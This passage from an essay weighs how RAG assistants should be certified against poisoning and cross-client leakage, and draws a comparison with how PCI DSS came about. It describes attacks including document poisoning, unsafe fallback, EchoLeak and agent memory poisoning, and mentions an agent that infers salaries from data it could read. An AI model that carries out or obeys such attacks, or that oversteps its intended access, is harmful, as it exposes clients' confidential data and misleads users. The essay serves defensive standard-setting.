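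A standards body could define the rates, the roles and the report format in the main text of a standard, and list the attacks, which change faster, in a dated annex with a new edition every six months. The OWASP AI Exchange, which updates its guide continuously, has already contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and another 70 to a draft European standard for the AI Act. But whoever writes the annex would in effect control the pass mark, because an unchanged product can fail against a harder set of attacks. Vendors will want to influence the annex, and buyers have good reason to limit that influence.

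Anthropic also worries that detailed rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. This is a good objection to requiring a separate index for every client. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that no client's marker may appear in another client's answers, since the vendor can meet that rule with any design.

### A RAG standard, a module or no certificate

Supporters of a separate RAG standard can argue that general standards keep leaving out the most important requirements. WDTA's RAG items, for example, set no numerical threshold. Xu and colleagues also argue that the path from the documents to the model needs its own controls, such as checks on what enters the document store. A committee that dealt only with RAG would have no good reason to leave the poisoning budget unspecified.

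However, a RAG product can fail in ways unrelated to retrieval. Ammann and colleagues stress that securing a RAG system "is not an isolated task", because it inherits the risks of the underlying system. A firm with a RAG certificate would still need evidence about logins, sessions and ordinary software faults, and the vendor would have to pay for two overlapping audits.

The OWASP AI Exchange makes the best case for covering RAG in a module inside a general standard. It describes RAG as "not a separate threat landscape", maps each RAG attack to an existing category and concludes that RAG needs no control category of its own. One audit could then cover the whole product, and a new attack would require a change in only one place.

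The same guide shows how much such a module would have to contain. One entry is unsafe fallback. If the service that checks permissions stops working, some systems carry on without the filter or send an old stored answer, and an attacker can cause the failure on purpose. A tester could check for this by switching the service off and asking for Client A's marker as Client B, but a general test of the model would miss it.

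A module could become a few vague lines in a long catalogue, as has happened before. But even if RAG needs no special controls, it may still need its own tests. A general standard could use ordinary categories for the controls and still prescribe a RAG-specific test, with budgets and a way to count successes. The first two camps may therefore disagree more about who should publish the test than about what it should measure.

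The third camp would issue no certificate and rely on guidance and expert testing. *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, cites a news report that OpenAI thinks prompt injection may never be "solved" for agents that browse the web. Anthropic likewise expects that no model will ever withstand every attack. In this camp's view, a certificate would tempt buyers to stop worrying about a weakness that nobody has fixed, and vendors would prepare for the known test while attackers switched to other attacks. Expert testers instead look for whatever is wrong with the particular product.

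This is a strong argument against a certificate that declares a product secure, but a weaker one against a certificate that reports a measured rate, because a 5% limit already assumes that some attacks succeed. It is also weaker for isolation, where reading the filter's code can settle more than attacks can. Expert testing alone would leave the accounting firm with two reports it can't compare, or with none if it can't afford the experts. A RAG module with its own test method therefore looks like the best of the three, provided somebody fills in the numbers and experts keep testing what the module leaves out.

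### When the assistant becomes an agent

All three positions assume that RAG will remain a recognisable kind of product, which is doubtful. An assistant that today searches the accounting firm's files may soon keep notes, send emails and file tax returns. NIST (2026) has already launched a standards initiative for AI agents and is extending its existing security frameworks to cover them. By the time a RAG standard appeared, buyers might be asking for a certificate for agents instead.

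Agents fail in ways that a retrieval test would miss. In an example from Anthropic, an agent with no access to the personnel system works out people's salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent was allowed to read all of these sources, so it would pass the isolation test.

But agents still retrieve text, and retrieval remains a separate way for attackers to get in. The OWASP AI Exchange calls it a second, mostly invisible input channel, because users see only their own question while the model also receives whatever the search selected. It adds that a system can be at risk even if it takes no actions. EchoLeak, for example, leaked data through an ordinary reply.

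Attackers can also poison an agent's memory. Xu and colleagues list three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records there to influence what the agent later retrieves, plans or does. Anthropic explains that memory poisoning is hard to catch because the defences checked the text when it arrived, and by the time the agent acts on it, the text is part of a context the agent trusts.

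At the accounting firm, the assistant might read a supplier's invoice in March, save a note with the false VAT deadline, and repeat the deadline in May, after somebody has deleted the invoice. A tester can measure how many falsehoods survive deletion by planting the documents, letting the assistant work with them, deleting them and asking again in a new session. If the assistant endorsed 40 falsehoods before the deletion and still endorses 12 of them afterwards, 30% survived.

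A standard could avoid becoming too narrow by covering any store from which text enters a prompt, whether the vendor calls it a document store, a memory or a cache. It would then apply to an agent's retrieval, and other tests would cover the agent's harmful actions. A standard that covered only files uploaded to a chatbot would probably be obsolete within a few years.

### How the card companies agreed

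Shops that take card payments follow a common security standard that no government imposed. Visa announced a security programme in 1999 and put it into effect in 2001, according to the payment company Worldpay. Mastercard, American Express and Discover soon had their own, so a shop that accepted several cards had to comply with several sets of rules. Many shops struggled to do so, while data breaches and online fraud were causing losses. In 2004 the card companies merged these four programmes and a fifth, from the Japanese company JCB, into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, according to arc42's *PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)*.

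Worldpay attributes the agreement to the confusion and the losses, but the card companies also had the power to enforce it. Verizon explains that the obligation to comply comes from the contracts merchants sign with card brands and payment processors. The brands and the acquirers (the banks that handle merchants' card payments) enforce it, not the council that maintains the standard. According to Manatt's *PCI DSS and Card Brands*, a business that doesn't comply risks penalties or losing the ability to accept cards. A few companies could thus stop others from accepting cards. They had already written rules, and merchants wanted fewer of them.

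The OWASP AI Exchange complains that AI security standards are complex, inconsistent and fragmented, and a RAG vendor may already have to answer questions based on half a dozen of them. No one in RAG has the card companies' power to impose a common standard. A model developer could refuse to supply vendors that fail a test, but those vendors could switch to a competitor or run an open model. AWS has made its customers responsible for prompt injection, so it has little reason to police it for them.

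The losses are also harder to see. Card fraud shows up on a statement, and somebody has to bear the cost. A false VAT deadline may look like an honest mistake, and no one may ever find out that a contract was copied. Anthropic believes that most attackers still earn more from phishing or ransomware than from attacking agents, though it expects this to change. Until then, the pressure that helped unite the card companies will be weaker for RAG.

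Even if losses rose, RAG would still differ from card payments in another way. A card number needs the same protection in every shop, so the card companies could write one set of twelve requirements for everyone. With RAG, whether a line from Client B's loan agreement is a leak depends on who reads it. A common RAG standard could specify the test and the report format, but each buyer would still have to supply its own disclosure policy.

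The nearest equivalent to a card brand may be a group of large buyers. If several banks or accounting networks put the same poisoning and isolation clauses in their contracts, vendors would have to run the same tests for all of them, and smaller firms could copy the clauses. The banks' request for voluntary guidance doesn't rule this out, since no law requires PCI DSS either. There is no sign yet that such a group is forming. Its members would first have to agree whether 11 endorsed falsehoods in 400 questions is too many.
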